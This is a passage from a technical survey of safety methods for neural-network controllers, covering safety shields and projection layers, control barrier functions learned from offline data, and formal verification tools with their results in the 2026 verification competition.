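The shield was active during and after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning caused between 3 and about 3.6 million violations per task during training, while the shielded version caused none. The largest system that Xiong and Jagannathan verified had 896 state variables, but it consisted of 32 copies of a 28-variable helicopter model, which is probably easier to verify than a single system with 896 interacting variables. Their method also requires linear dynamics and bounded noise.

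Yun and colleagues combine a backup controller with a projection layer in a method called PS2-RL. For the car, the backup could be full braking, and the states known to be safe could be those in which the car is parked. Simulating the backup for two seconds from 10 m/s then gives the familiar rule that the car needs a gap of 10 metres. With a simulation of only one second, no speed above 5 m/s would count as safe, because the car could not stop in time. A backup that brakes at only 2.5 m/s² would require a gap of 20 metres.

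A better backup therefore leaves the network more freedom, and PS2-RL trains the backup by reinforcement learning. The training objective equals βᴺ if the backup reaches the safe region in N steps, and zero if it breaks a rule first or never arrives. With β = 0.98, the objective is 0.67 for arriving in 20 steps and 0.45 for 40, so the backup learns to get there safely and quickly. Only the small region around the resting point and its linear controller need a safety proof. The trained backup doesn't need one, because a bad backup only shrinks the set of states that pass the simulation. In any state that passes, the backup's own command is permitted, so the permitted set can't be empty.

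Yun and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two tasks that reward unsafe behaviour. A wheeled vehicle has to follow a path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, but it must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane. A quadrotor has to fly a loop that peaks at 3.5 metres, but it must stay below a ceiling of 3 metres. They trained each method ten times and ran every controller for 1,000 episodes. The errors in the table are typical distances from the path.

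| Method | Vehicle, safe episodes | Vehicle, sideways error | Quadrotor, safe episodes | Quadrotor, position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, low weight | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty, high weight | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrange multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO (another cost-limit method) | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Barrier-function filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
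| Switching shield | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The heavy penalty was almost as safe as the projection, but it comes with no proof, and the vehicle's sideways error was twice as large. The switching shield failed in 2.2% of the vehicle's episodes. Yun and colleagues suggest the shield switched rapidly back and forth at the edge of the lane.

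The learned backup could rescue the quadrotor from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. This largely explains the smaller tracking error. Training took about 4.6 hours for the vehicle and 13.4 hours for the quadrotor, and computing each command on a graphics processor took 0.34 and 0.62 milliseconds, respectively. The computation needed to simulate the backup grows at most with the cube of the number of state variables, whereas the computation needed for a grid grows exponentially.

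The proof assumes that the model is known and has no random disturbances, that the system starts inside the safe set, and that the controller acts often enough. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, rules based on camera images, and tests on real hardware to future work, so PS2-RL does not solve the problem of the worn brakes.

### Computing the projection

For a single linear limit a·u ≥ c, the projection has a short formula:

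u = π(x) + a · max(0, c − a·π(x)) / ‖a‖².

In the car example, a is 1 and c is 2.47, so the correction is 1.47 and the command becomes 2.47.

Ju and colleagues use almost the same formula for a four-legged robot, with a limit learned from data. But they add a term to the denominator that grows as several networks' estimates of the robot's safety diverge. If that term were 1 in the car example, the correction would shrink to about 0.73 and the car would brake at only 1.73 m/s². The added term makes the rule soft, and the correction is weakest where the estimates are least certain. They partly offset this by giving more weight to the networks with the most pessimistic estimates.

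Enforcing several limits at once is harder, because correcting a command for one limit may break another. HardNet, an earlier design, has a direct formula for several linear limits, but only if they are independent, so there can't be more limits than command variables. Zhao and colleagues tested it where this condition doesn't hold, on a point that moves between three obstacles with two velocity commands. HardNet's violation rate was 2.97%, no better than the 2.67% of a network trained with a penalty.

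Zhao and colleagues' own design, CAffNet-Lite, had no violations in five training runs. If the network's command breaks a limit, CAffNet-Lite calculates a candidate correction for each limit alone and for each set of n limits, where n is the number of command variables. It discards candidates that break any other limit and uses the closest of the rest. The network also learns where along a limit its corrected commands should land and how fast the barrier function may fall. They prove that at least one candidate remains whenever some command satisfies all the limits.

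All the networks in this test learned to imitate an unsafe command that drives straight towards the goal regardless of obstacles. The result is therefore direct evidence that a projection can enforce a rule that the training labels break. The projection took 11.3 seconds for the test set, compared with 0.44 seconds for a plain network and 13 to 15 seconds for conventional filters, which solve an optimisation problem at every step. The number of candidates rises steeply with the number of command variables, from 130 with three variables and ten limits to 38,780 with six variables and 20 limits.

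Other designs approach the permitted set over many steps. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) splits a convex permitted set into two simpler sets and projects onto them in turn. After a limited number of rounds, the output satisfies all equations exactly, such as those linking successive positions in a plan, but satisfies the other limits only approximately. Enough rounds make the remaining error as small as the engineer wants.

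*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles curved limits by replacing each one with a straight-line approximation at the current point, taking a damped step towards satisfying it, and repeating. Suppose a command u must satisfy u² ≤ 1 and the network outputs 2. With the damping value from the paper's experiment, the first four steps give 1.264, 1.038, 1.003 and 1.0002. The command gets very close to the limit but stays slightly above it. An engineer can allow for this by setting a slightly stricter limit.

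Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks towards zero if the limits are smooth enough and the method can't get stuck at a point that breaks them. They trained a network to plan ten steps for a wheeled vehicle passing an obstacle, and used 500 correction steps per plan. Across 100 starting positions, the largest violation of the obstacle rule was 0.006, compared with 0.045 for a network trained with a penalty. The largest error in satisfying the equations of motion was 0.058, compared with 0.209. The plans' objective values, where lower is better, were on average 1.4% higher than the best possible plan's, compared with 25% higher for the penalty network.

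None of these designs can handle the post in the road in a single projection, because the safe steering angles form two separate intervals. *ShardNet* is designed for permitted sets with several separate regions. A second network predicts which region is closest to the proposed command, and the layer then projects the command onto that region. If the prediction is wrong, the car may swerve further than necessary, but it still gets a permitted command, so the guarantee does not depend on how well either network has learned.

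On a simple system with two state variables, *ShardNet* was safe in every test that used a verified control invariant set. With an unverified learned set, 20 of 3,000 runs broke the safety rule, and in 5 runs the layer found no permitted command. Projection makes errors in the set more dangerous because it moves unsafe commands exactly to the edge of the set, where a learned set is most likely to be wrong.

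| Design | Permitted sets | Guarantee | Main cost or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Independent linear limits | Exact | No more limits than command variables |
| CAffNet-Lite | Any number of linear limits | Exact if some command satisfies them all | Many candidates when there are many command variables |
| Πnet | Convex sets | Exact for equations, approximate for other limits | Repeated projections for each output |
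| HardNet++ | Curved limits | Approximate, under smoothness and other conditions | 500 correction steps per output in the test |
| ShardNet | Several separate regions with flat sides | Exact if at least one region is not empty | Needs a control invariant set, tested only on small systems |
| PS2-RL | Commands that keep a backup controller available | Closed-loop safety in a known model | Simulates the backup at every step |

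For every design except PS2-RL, the guarantee in the table covers only the network's output, not the closed loop.

### Removing the layer after training

A network trained with a projection layer does not necessarily learn to be safe without it. In the car example, the layer changes proposals of 0, 1 and 2 m/s² to 2.47 m/s², so they produce the same training loss. Training therefore doesn't push the network from 1 towards 2.47, and the network can keep proposing commands that would cause a crash without the layer.

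Yun and colleagues tested this by switching off the layer in their best quadrotor controller. All 1,000 episodes were safe with the layer on, but with it off the quadrotor crossed the ceiling in every episode, and its largest overshoot averaged about half a metre. The task makes this result more likely, because it rewards the quadrotor for following a path that crosses the ceiling. Even so, an engineer can't remove the layer after training to save computation and keep the guarantee, and a fault that disables the layer also removes the guarantee.

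One remedy is to add the size of the correction to the training loss, so the network learns to propose commands that need less correction. Ju and colleagues use the squared distance between the proposed and corrected commands, which would be (1 − 2.47)² in the car example. Cao and Borrelli's interleaved safety steps work similarly. But even a low violation rate without the filter supports a weaker claim about compliance than the active filter does.

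### When the filter corrects most commands

A network that learned from unsafe data will need frequent correction, so the filter will determine many of the car's commands. From 10.5 metres, the filter replaces every command from the careless network until the car stops. The filter also controls the car poorly, because it changes the present command as little as possible and gives no weight to comfort or progress. If the car starts 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, steady braking at 2.5 m/s² would stop it in time. With a network that does not brake, the filter lets the car hold its speed for 10 metres and then brakes at the maximum of 5 m/s².

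Forcing commands into the permitted set may cause little loss of performance if the underlying controller is good. In the racing study, the filter added less than 1% to the expert's lap time. The loss was much larger for the quadrotor when Yun and colleagues added the projection layer only after training the network to fly the loop without constraints. All episodes were safe, but tracking errors were about 1.7 to 1.8 times as large as those of the network trained with the layer. In Xiong and Jagannathan's study, controllers trained with a shield also did better, earning more reward than ordinary ones on 19 of 24 tasks.

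Zhao and colleagues provide the closest test of unsafe training commands. They measured the average squared difference between each controller's commands and the unsafe ones it was meant to follow. A conventional filter applied directly to the unsafe commands scored 1,095 with ω = 0.1 and did not reach the goal. With ω = 10, it reached the goal and scored 379. CAffNet-Lite scored 226. Part of this improvement comes from learning how fast the barrier function may fall, and the score varied considerably between training runs.

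In another of their examples, a network trained with a penalty heads into a gap between two obstacles. A filter added after training prevents a collision but intervenes too late to steer the network around the obstacles, so it gets stuck. The network trained with the constraint built in avoids the gap from the start. Zhao and colleagues report that networks with an added filter got stuck more often in general.

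## Safety certificates learned from data

A filter that forces commands into a permitted set can be no safer than the set. For complex systems, researchers often train a network to represent this set, so flaws in the training data can make the filter unsafe.

### The conditions for a barrier function

A barrier function h gives every state a number, and the states with h ≥ 0 form the claimed safe set. The claim is correct if h meets three conditions:

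1. h ≥ 0 in every state from which the system may start.
2. h < 0 in every state that breaks the rule.
3. In every state with h ≥ 0, some allowed command makes ḣ + ωh ≥ 0, where ḣ is the rate of change of h and ω is a positive constant.

The third condition lets h fall quickly far from the edge of the set, more slowly near it, and not at all on the edge. A controller whose commands always satisfy this condition therefore keeps the system in the set. If the controller is already fixed, its commands must satisfy the condition, and h is usually called a barrier certificate.

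For the car, the gap d is not a valid barrier function h, even though it is positive until the car reaches the wall. The gap shrinks at the car's current speed v, however hard the car brakes. With ω = 1, a car travelling at 10 m/s, 5 metres from the wall, has ḣ + ωh = −10 + 5 = −5, and no command can change this value.

The margin d − v²/10 is valid because full braking holds it constant. A two-second rule, h = d − 2v, is also valid at speeds up to 10 m/s. When the car brakes at rate b, h changes at rate 2b − v. Under full braking this rate is 10 − v, which is never negative at these speeds. But at 10 m/s the rule requires a gap of 20 metres, twice what the margin requires.

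### Training a network to meet the conditions

To train a network as a barrier function, researchers turn the conditions into losses. Each loss is zero if the network meets the condition by at least a small amount ε:

- in a state labelled safe, max(0, ε − h)
- in a state labelled unsafe, max(0, ε + h)
- for the rate of change, max(0, ε − ḣ − ωh)

In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained a barrier function and a controller together in this way. They didn't need demonstrations, because they knew the equations of motion and could sample any state. For a car following a straight path, they used a grid of 256 by 256 states, which is coverage that a log of demonstrations doesn't provide.

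A log also contains only the commands that the demonstrators gave, whereas the third condition is met if any allowed command would work. Suppose the car is 10.5 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, so its margin is 0.5 metres, and the demonstrator brakes at only 1 m/s². The margin then falls at 8 m/s. With ω = 10, the condition allows it to fall at no more than 5 m/s. Full braking would easily meet this limit, but the logged command gives the correct barrier function a loss of at least 3, so training moves away from that function.

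*Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (Yu, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) found that standard neural barrier functions did worse when the data came from several controllers. Its method trains a second network to learn which command would raise h the most, then uses that command instead of the recorded one in the rate-of-change loss.

### Safe, unsafe and mislabelled examples

As with hazard values, safe examples alone do not determine the boundary. A network that outputs h = 1 everywhere has zero loss on these examples, but a filter based on it would permit every command. *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* (2022) adds a loss to prevent this when safe examples outnumber unsafe ones.

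Unsafe examples rule out this solution, but recorded crashes don't directly show from which earlier states a crash was already unavoidable. The car 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s has not crashed yet, but it can no longer stop in time. If h were positive there, it would have to become negative before the crash, which would break the third condition. The rate-of-change loss can therefore move the boundary back from the wall to the last point at which the car could still stop, if the data cover the states in between.

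Labeling a state safe when a crash from it is unavoidable undermines the certificate. No valid barrier function can be positive in such a state, so training has to violate either the label or the rate-of-change condition. If it keeps the label, the filter will let the car enter that state.

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for groups of robots that must avoid each other. The method simulates the latest version of the controller from each state and labels the state safe only if a fixed number of steps passes without a collision. It labels collision states unsafe and leaves the rest unlabelled. The simulation must be long enough to include any crash the controller is heading towards. For the car 8 metres from the wall, a one-second simulation would end about a tenth of a second before the crash, and the method would label the state safe. In the robot tests, short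 simulations greatly reduced the share of robots that avoided collisions.

The opposite error, labelling a safe state unsafe, is usually less dangerous because it makes the safe set smaller. But it can also ruin the boundary between safe and unsafe states if the two labels end up close together. An earlier method, the in-distribution barrier function (iDBF), uses only safe demonstrations and labels a state unsafe if a command the demonstrators probably wouldn't have given leads to it. Where the demonstrations are dense, this can mislabel a safe state, because another demonstrator may have passed safely through almost the same state.

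*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) tested iDBF on a robot that had to drive around an obstacle. With an iDBF filter, a standard feedback controller collided in every run, while a cloned controller collided in 3.4% of runs but reached its goal in only 9.6%. Neither controller collided when the filter used a barrier function trained on correctly labelled states.

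### Avoiding unfamiliar states

A filter's corrections can push the system into states missing from the log. The network's values of h are least reliable there, and a single value that is too high can lead the filter to permit a dangerous command.

Tabbara and Sibai's method, the conservative control barrier function (CCBF), gives unfamiliar states a lower safety value, h. From each safe state in the log, it tries random commands and predicts the next state with a learned model of the system. An extra loss lowers h in the predicted states, mainly where h is highest. The filter therefore tends to keep the system close to the data as well as away from known violations.

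The filters were tested on a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit. The table shows the average cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Controller | No filter | Standard neural barrier | CCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of all trajectories | 2.26 | 5.05 | 0.94 |
| Clone of safe trajectories | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The standard filter more than doubled the first clone's violations. CCBF brought them just below the limit, but cloning only the safe trajectories worked much better, even without a filter. But on a navigation task in which the robot saw only camera images, the clone of safe trajectories without a filter collided in 22% of runs, while the clone of all trajectories with CCBF had no collisions in 50 runs. A learned filter can therefore improve safety more than removing unsafe trajectories from the training data on some tasks, and less on others.

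### Learning from what happened next

CCBF needs a label for every state it learns from. V-OCBF, a method by Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, needs only a function ℓ that measures the present distance from a violation and is negative once a violation has occurred. It then works backwards through the log with the rule

h(x) = min(ℓ(x), h(x′)),

where x′ is the next recorded state. The result is like FISOR's hazard value with the sign reversed: the lowest ℓ still to come. A discount factor stops training from settling on a constant.

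Similar states in the log may have led to different outcomes because one driver braked and another did not. V-OCBF gives more weight to the better outcomes during training, since a state is safe if some command would have kept the system safe. It does not rely on the best outcome alone, because in a noisy system that outcome could be due to luck. It never evaluates commands missing from the log, so it needs a model of the system only when the filter is in use.

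Tayal and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated ground vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle. They ran 500 episodes with each of five random seeds.

| Controller | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| Clone without a filter | 51.1% |
| COptiDICE | 31.1% |
| Clone with standard neural barrier | 7.5% |
| Clone with iDBF | 7.1% |
| Clone with CCBF | 6.4% |
| FISOR | 4.2% |
| Clone with V-OCBF | 1.7% |

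All four barrier functions made the clone far safer, but none eliminated violations. When the filter used the true equations of motion instead of a learned model, V-OCBF's violation rate fell to 0.5%, which suggests that model errors caused most of its remaining violations. Using a learned model both in the filter and to train the barrier function raised the rate to 5.4%.

### Filling in missing labels

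Yu and colleagues' method is designed for logs in which only some labels are certain. If a trajectory ends in a collision, they label the collision unsafe and leave the nine steps before it unlabelled. During training, the method labels each of these states safe if the best command leads to a state that resembles the labelled data and where h is positive, and unsafe otherwise. Because the barrier function helps to label its own training data, early mistakes could reinforce themselves. To reduce this risk, the method starts labelling only after the first tenth of training.

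A test on a real robot used 40 minutes of recorded manual driving around pedestrians, including 25 minutes of failed attempts. The robot then succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, compared with 14 for a standard neural barrier function and 26 for the best conventional navigation system. The failures all involved pedestrians who moved in ways absent from the training data.

If nobody has written down the rule, the labels have to come from the expert's behaviour. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* assumes that the expert would follow a known controller if there were no rule. The method, ICL-CBF, runs that controller with a filter and compares the states it visits with the expert's. The expert was probably avoiding the states that only the filtered controller visits, so the method adds them to the inferred constraint and repeats.

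On a simulated quadrotor that had to stay off the ground, the resulting filter failed to prevent a crash in 17.1% of runs. With true labels instead of inferred ones, its crash rate was 1.5%. A slower version of the method, which updates the barrier function throughout training, reduced the crash rate with inferred labels to 9.3%. Two earlier methods that also learn from safe demonstrations, iDBF and ROCBF, had crash rates of 65.7% and 75%. For a simple car, the inferred labels worked nearly as well as the true ones, with a collision rate of 1.8% compared with 0.3%.

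### Why a small error matters

The quadrotor still crashed occasionally even when the labels were correct, because a network can fit its labels well and get the boundary slightly wrong. A slight error can invalidate a barrier function's guarantee.

Suppose training produces h = d − v²/10.1 for the car. At 10 m/s, this puts the boundary at 9.9 metres instead of 10, so h classifies almost every state correctly. But on the boundary, even full braking cannot stop h from falling. A car that starts braking there at 10 m/s hits the wall at about 1 m/s.

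Zero training loss does not rule out such errors, because the loss is computed only on the sampled states. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) makes this point about neural certificates in general. It also notes that the proof behind GCBF+ applies to any number of robots, but only if the learned function meets the proof's conditions, which nobody verified for the trained network. Tabbara and Sibai say their method offers no formal guarantee, and Tayal and colleagues say their barrier function is not a verified certificate.

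### Exact checks

An exact check has to cover every state on the boundary. This is possible for networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the state space into regions with flat sides, and h is linear in the state within each region.

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves that the system can't leave the set if and only if h, calculated with the linear formula of each region that the boundary crosses, never falls at any boundary point. The paper's algorithm first finds one of these regions by repeatedly halving the line between a point inside the set and a point outside it. It then follows the boundary from region to region, searching each one for a state where h would fall. If it finds such a state, the certificate is wrong; otherwise,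 a solver tries to prove that none exists.

The algorithm confirmed 17 of 24 trained certificates and refuted the other seven, so training had produced a false certificate in more than a quarter of the cases. A different barrier function might still be valid for a system whose certificate was refuted. An earlier method could confirm only five certificates and refute none.

Exact checks become slow as systems grow. Checking a network of 24 hidden neurons for a system with six state variables took about 8,000 times as long as checking a network of 32 for a system with two. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) reduces the work by training the network to have fewer regions along its boundary. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) calculates the loss over whole sets of states, so the certificate is valid once training converges and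 needs no separate check.

### Finding and repairing the errors

A failed check can also provide new training data. Many methods search for states where the certificate violates a condition, called counterexamples, then train on them and repeat until an exact check succeeds. A common search method follows the gradient of the loss from random starting points. It can miss some counterexamples, which the slow exact check then has to find.

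Probabilistic enumeration tries to map all the input regions where a network makes errors, with a stated level of confidence. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find situations in which a navigation network would give unsafe commands, then builds a barrier function to keep the robot away from them. The robots broke no safety rules in tests. However, the paper argues that the remaining states form a valid safe set based only on the set's shape, which does not show that the robot can always stay inside it.

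*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) applies enumeration to the certificate itself and keeps the exact check at the end. Under a fixed backup controller, every state in the certified set must obey the rule, and the next state must also be in the set. Randomised decision trees divide the state space into boxes and identify those likely to contain violations. The method samples states from these boxes, discards any that meet both conditions, and trains the certificate on the rest. When it stops finding violations, an exact solver checks the whole state space.

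The table compares this with a slope-based search. Coverage is the share of truly safe states that the certified set contains, and the times are averages over three training runs.

| System (state variables) | Coverage, slope-based search | Coverage, enumeration | Time, slope-based search | Time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 96.9% | 97.4% | 4 min | 2 min |
| Unicycle (3) | 94.3% | 94.6% | 97 min | 21 min |
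| Small racing car (4) | none | 61.6% | over 150 min | 29 min |
| Cart and pole (4) | 45.9% | 45.0% | 139 min | 33 min |
| Robot arm (6) | 49.0% | 69.9% | 133 min | 29 min |

Enumeration was faster on every system, and it was the only method that produced a certificate for the racing car. Choosing states at random instead of from the boxes also failed on the robot arm. The successful certificates for the larger systems still left out many safe states, so a filter using them would forbid those states unnecessarily.

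The method trains neural models of the closed loop and the safety rule on sampled data, and the exact solver checks the certificate against these models. The guarantee therefore assumes that the closed-loop model is exact within the certified set, so flawed data can still undermine a certificate that passes the check.

Clement and colleagues tested the racing car's certificate as a filter in a realistic simulator, with randomly placed obstacles, sensor errors and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds. The car collided in all five runs with the ordinary controller and in four with the backup controller. With the filter, it never collided, although the filter overrode the ordinary controller about 58% of the time. Five runs are too few to show that collisions are rare with the filter.

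The certificate covers only runs that start in the certified set and assumes a corridor of constant width, so the backup controller's collisions do not contradict it. The filtered car also braked whenever it was about to leave the certified set, and the proof does not include this braking. Its success therefore came from the certificate, backup controller and emergency braking together. With the same certificate, a physical car one-tenth of normal size avoided six obstacles on a track it had not driven before.

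## Verifying the network on its own

The exact checks for learned certificates belong to a larger family of methods that prove facts about neural networks. Engineers can also apply these methods directly to a trained controller, whatever data it learned from. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that testing alone can't rule out failures, whereas a proof covers every input in a stated region. For small controllers, the best tools now often find such a proof, or a counterexample, within seconds.

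### What a verifier has to decide

In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) define the task with two conditions, P on the network's inputs and Q on its outputs. The verifier must decide whether the output satisfies Q for every input that satisfies P. For the car, P might be a gap of 10 to 12 metres and a speed of 9 to 10 m/s, and Q might be braking of at least 4.5 m/s².

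A verifier can prove the property or refute it with a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but leads to an output that violates Q. It can also return "unknown", usually because it ran out of time or its estimates were too coarse.

The region contains infinitely many inputs, so the verifier has to calculate with whole ranges of inputs at once instead of trying them one by one.

### A network with two neurons

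Consider the small network

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for inputs x from 0 to 2. Up to x = 1 the second neuron outputs zero, so y = x. Beyond that, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 1. Suppose the specification says that y must never exceed 1.5.

Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2 for the first neuron's output. The second neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The difference lies between −1 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the limit of 1.5. Its upper end cannot be reached, because the first neuron outputs 2 only when x = 2 and the second outputs 0 only when x ≤ 1.

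Splitting the inputs at x = 1 solves the problem. In each half, the whole network is a single linear formula, y = x on the left and y = 1 on the right. The two halves together give the true range of 0 to 1, which proves the limit.

The verifier has to use these formulas because intervals alone would still give a range of 0 to 2 for the right half. Without the formulas, it would have to split further, into pieces no wider than 0.5, to prove the limit.

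### Bound propagation

Linear bound propagation, the idea behind CROWN, works with formulas without splitting first. It carries two straight lines per neuron through the network, one above the neuron's output and one below. In the example, the first neuron's output is exactly x. The second neuron's output never rises above the line x/2 and never falls below the line α(x − 1), where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. Subtracting these lines from x gives

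x/2 ≤ y ≤ x − α(x − 1).

With α = 0, the upper bound is 2, the same as with intervals. With α = 1, it is exactly 1, which proves that the limit holds without any split.

The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically, using the same kind of gradient method that trains networks. It won the field's annual competition in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

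### Branch and bound

Even the best lines can be too loose. If x ranges from −1 to 2, both neurons switch on somewhere in the range, and the lowest upper bound that such lines can give is 4/3, although the true maximum is still 1. This bound is enough to prove a limit of 1.5 but not a limit of 1.2.

Splitting the region at x = 0 fixes this. To the left, both neurons output zero, and to the right, the earlier bound of 1 applies. Branch and bound repeats this process. It calculates bounds for the whole region, splits the region if the bounds are too loose, and continues with each part it hasn't yet proved. It stops when it has proved every part, found a counterexample, or run out of time.

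Verifiers can split either the inputs or the neurons. Splitting a neuron means treating the cases where it is on and off separately. Halving the range of each of five sensor readings creates 32 boxes, but halving the range of every pixel in a 28 by 28 image would create 2⁷⁸⁴. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on large ones. The β part of α,β-CROWN's method is an efficient way of including in its bounds whether each split neuron is on or off.

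### Solvers

Another approach is to have a solver search for a counterexample, an x between 0 and 2 for which y is greater than 1.5. Each ReLU neuron creates two cases, and each combination of cases leaves only linear equations and inequalities to solve.

In the example, the first neuron is on throughout. If the second is off, then x ≤ 1 and y = x, so y is at most 1. If it is on, y = 1. Neither case contains a counterexample, which proves that the limit of 1.5 holds. With a limit of 0.8, the first case would contain a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

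Marabou is a well-known verifier of this kind. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) describes it as based on linear programming and satisfiability modulo theories, a technique that combines a search through logical cases with arithmetic inside each case.

A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a solver has to rule out large groups of them at once. For example, if bounds show that a neuron is always off, half of the combinations can be ruled out. NeuralSAT, another verifier, also records combinations of choices that led to contradictions so that it doesn't try them again. Many tools mix the approaches, including α,β-CROWN, which uses a solver on some smaller networks.

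### The aircraft-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is the oldest benchmark in the field. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. The five inputs to each network are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five pieces of advice, and the system follows the one with the lowest score.

Engineers wrote ten properties for these networks. Verifiers check the first four on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 186 checks.

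Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" not get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This means the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet (17 kilometres) away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. Property 3 requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

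In the 2026 competition, the tools α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each settled all 186 checks, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of about two minutes per check. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Property 1 held on all 45 networks, but five of the first nine checks of property 2 failed. A failure of property 2 means that the network recommends an unnecessary but probably harmless turn to avoid a distant, slow aircraft. A failure of property 3 would be far more serious, since the network would report no conflict when another aircraft was coming straight at its own. The number of failed checks is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a controller is.

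A good search can find most of these failures without proving anything. SobolBox, which samples inputs and then looks for extreme outputs nearby, found 42 of the 47 but missed the other five.

### What the tools can handle

The main track of the competition had 3,373 checks, including many on image networks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 (94%). Vibecheck came second with 3,108, although its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Marabou did not take part.

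α,β-CROWN settled every check in the five benchmarks closest to control:

| Benchmark | What the tools check | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advice for avoiding another aircraft | 139 | 47 |
| LinearizeNN | Whether an aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a simpler linear model | 59 | 1 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Properties of a cruise-control network | 34 | 16 |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for simple control systems | 6 | 6 |
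| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 68 | 12 |

These networks have few inputs (two to six in the four benchmarks for which Ladner and colleagues give a number), but the choice of tool still matters. PyRAT settled only eight of the 80 quadrotor checks, and in all eight it refuted the property.

Image networks are harder to verify. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 checks in a set that included many deliberately difficult ones. The difficulty depends on the size of the input region as well as the number of parameters. The same tool proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters, but some of those properties allow changes to only a single pixel.

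Verifiers can also be wrong, since they are complex programs. The organisers recorded 94 cases in which NeuralSAT gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and one such case for α,β-CROWN. They hope that verifiers will eventually have to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Rounding is a less obvious source of error. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the computer running it rounds every result. In the cruise-control benchmark, for example, α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties and two other tools refuted 17. That makes 51, so the organisers must have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for at least one property. Their rules allow this when the counterexample breaks the output limit only within a tolerance of 0.0001. An engineer can avoid such borderline cases by proving a slightly stricter limit than the real one.

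### A navigation network that no tool could verify

Training a network to meet a specification should make that specification easier to prove afterwards, and several studies have tested this. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) did so with a small robot car. They took 385 photographs of a track made of Lego road plates and trained a network to find the centre of the track in each one, which is the point the car steers towards.

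The specification required that a small change to the pixels move the predicted point only slightly. Bukhari and colleagues trained one network on the photographs alone and another with an added logical loss. In tests, the second network satisfied the specification far more often, including on images that a search had altered to cause violations.

They then tried to prove the rule for both networks. They found α,β-CROWN unsuitable, at least without modification, for networks that output a position instead of a category. Of four other verifiers, one returned "unknown", two did not support the network's operations, and one stopped with an error.

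Another tool, NNV, could at least calculate bounds on the predicted point. The table shows these bounds in pixels for one photograph. Each image was 112 by 112 pixels.

| Largest change to each pixel | Direction | Trained on data alone | Trained with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Horizontal | 9 to 107 | 8 to 107 |
| 0.001 | Vertical | 19 to 97 | 15 to 97 |
| 0.01 | Horizontal | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 |
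| 0.01 | Vertical | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 |

Training with the rule widened the bounds slightly. For the larger change, the bounds cover the whole image, so they contain no information. Bukhari and colleagues take the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. But the bounds may be loose, like the interval of −1 to 2 in the two-neuron example, so they don't show that the network breaks the rule.

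Some of these obstacles have since shrunk. Bukhari and colleagues blamed much of the difficulty on two layer types, max-pooling and tanh, and the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN supports both. A more basic problem is that nobody can specify which pixel patterns are pictures of a road. The proofs Bukhari and colleagues attempted would have applied only to small regions around existing photographs, with no guarantee for a new one. Controllers that receive a few physical measurements do not have this problem, because an engineer can state the full range of each measurement.

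### Better losses and more proofs

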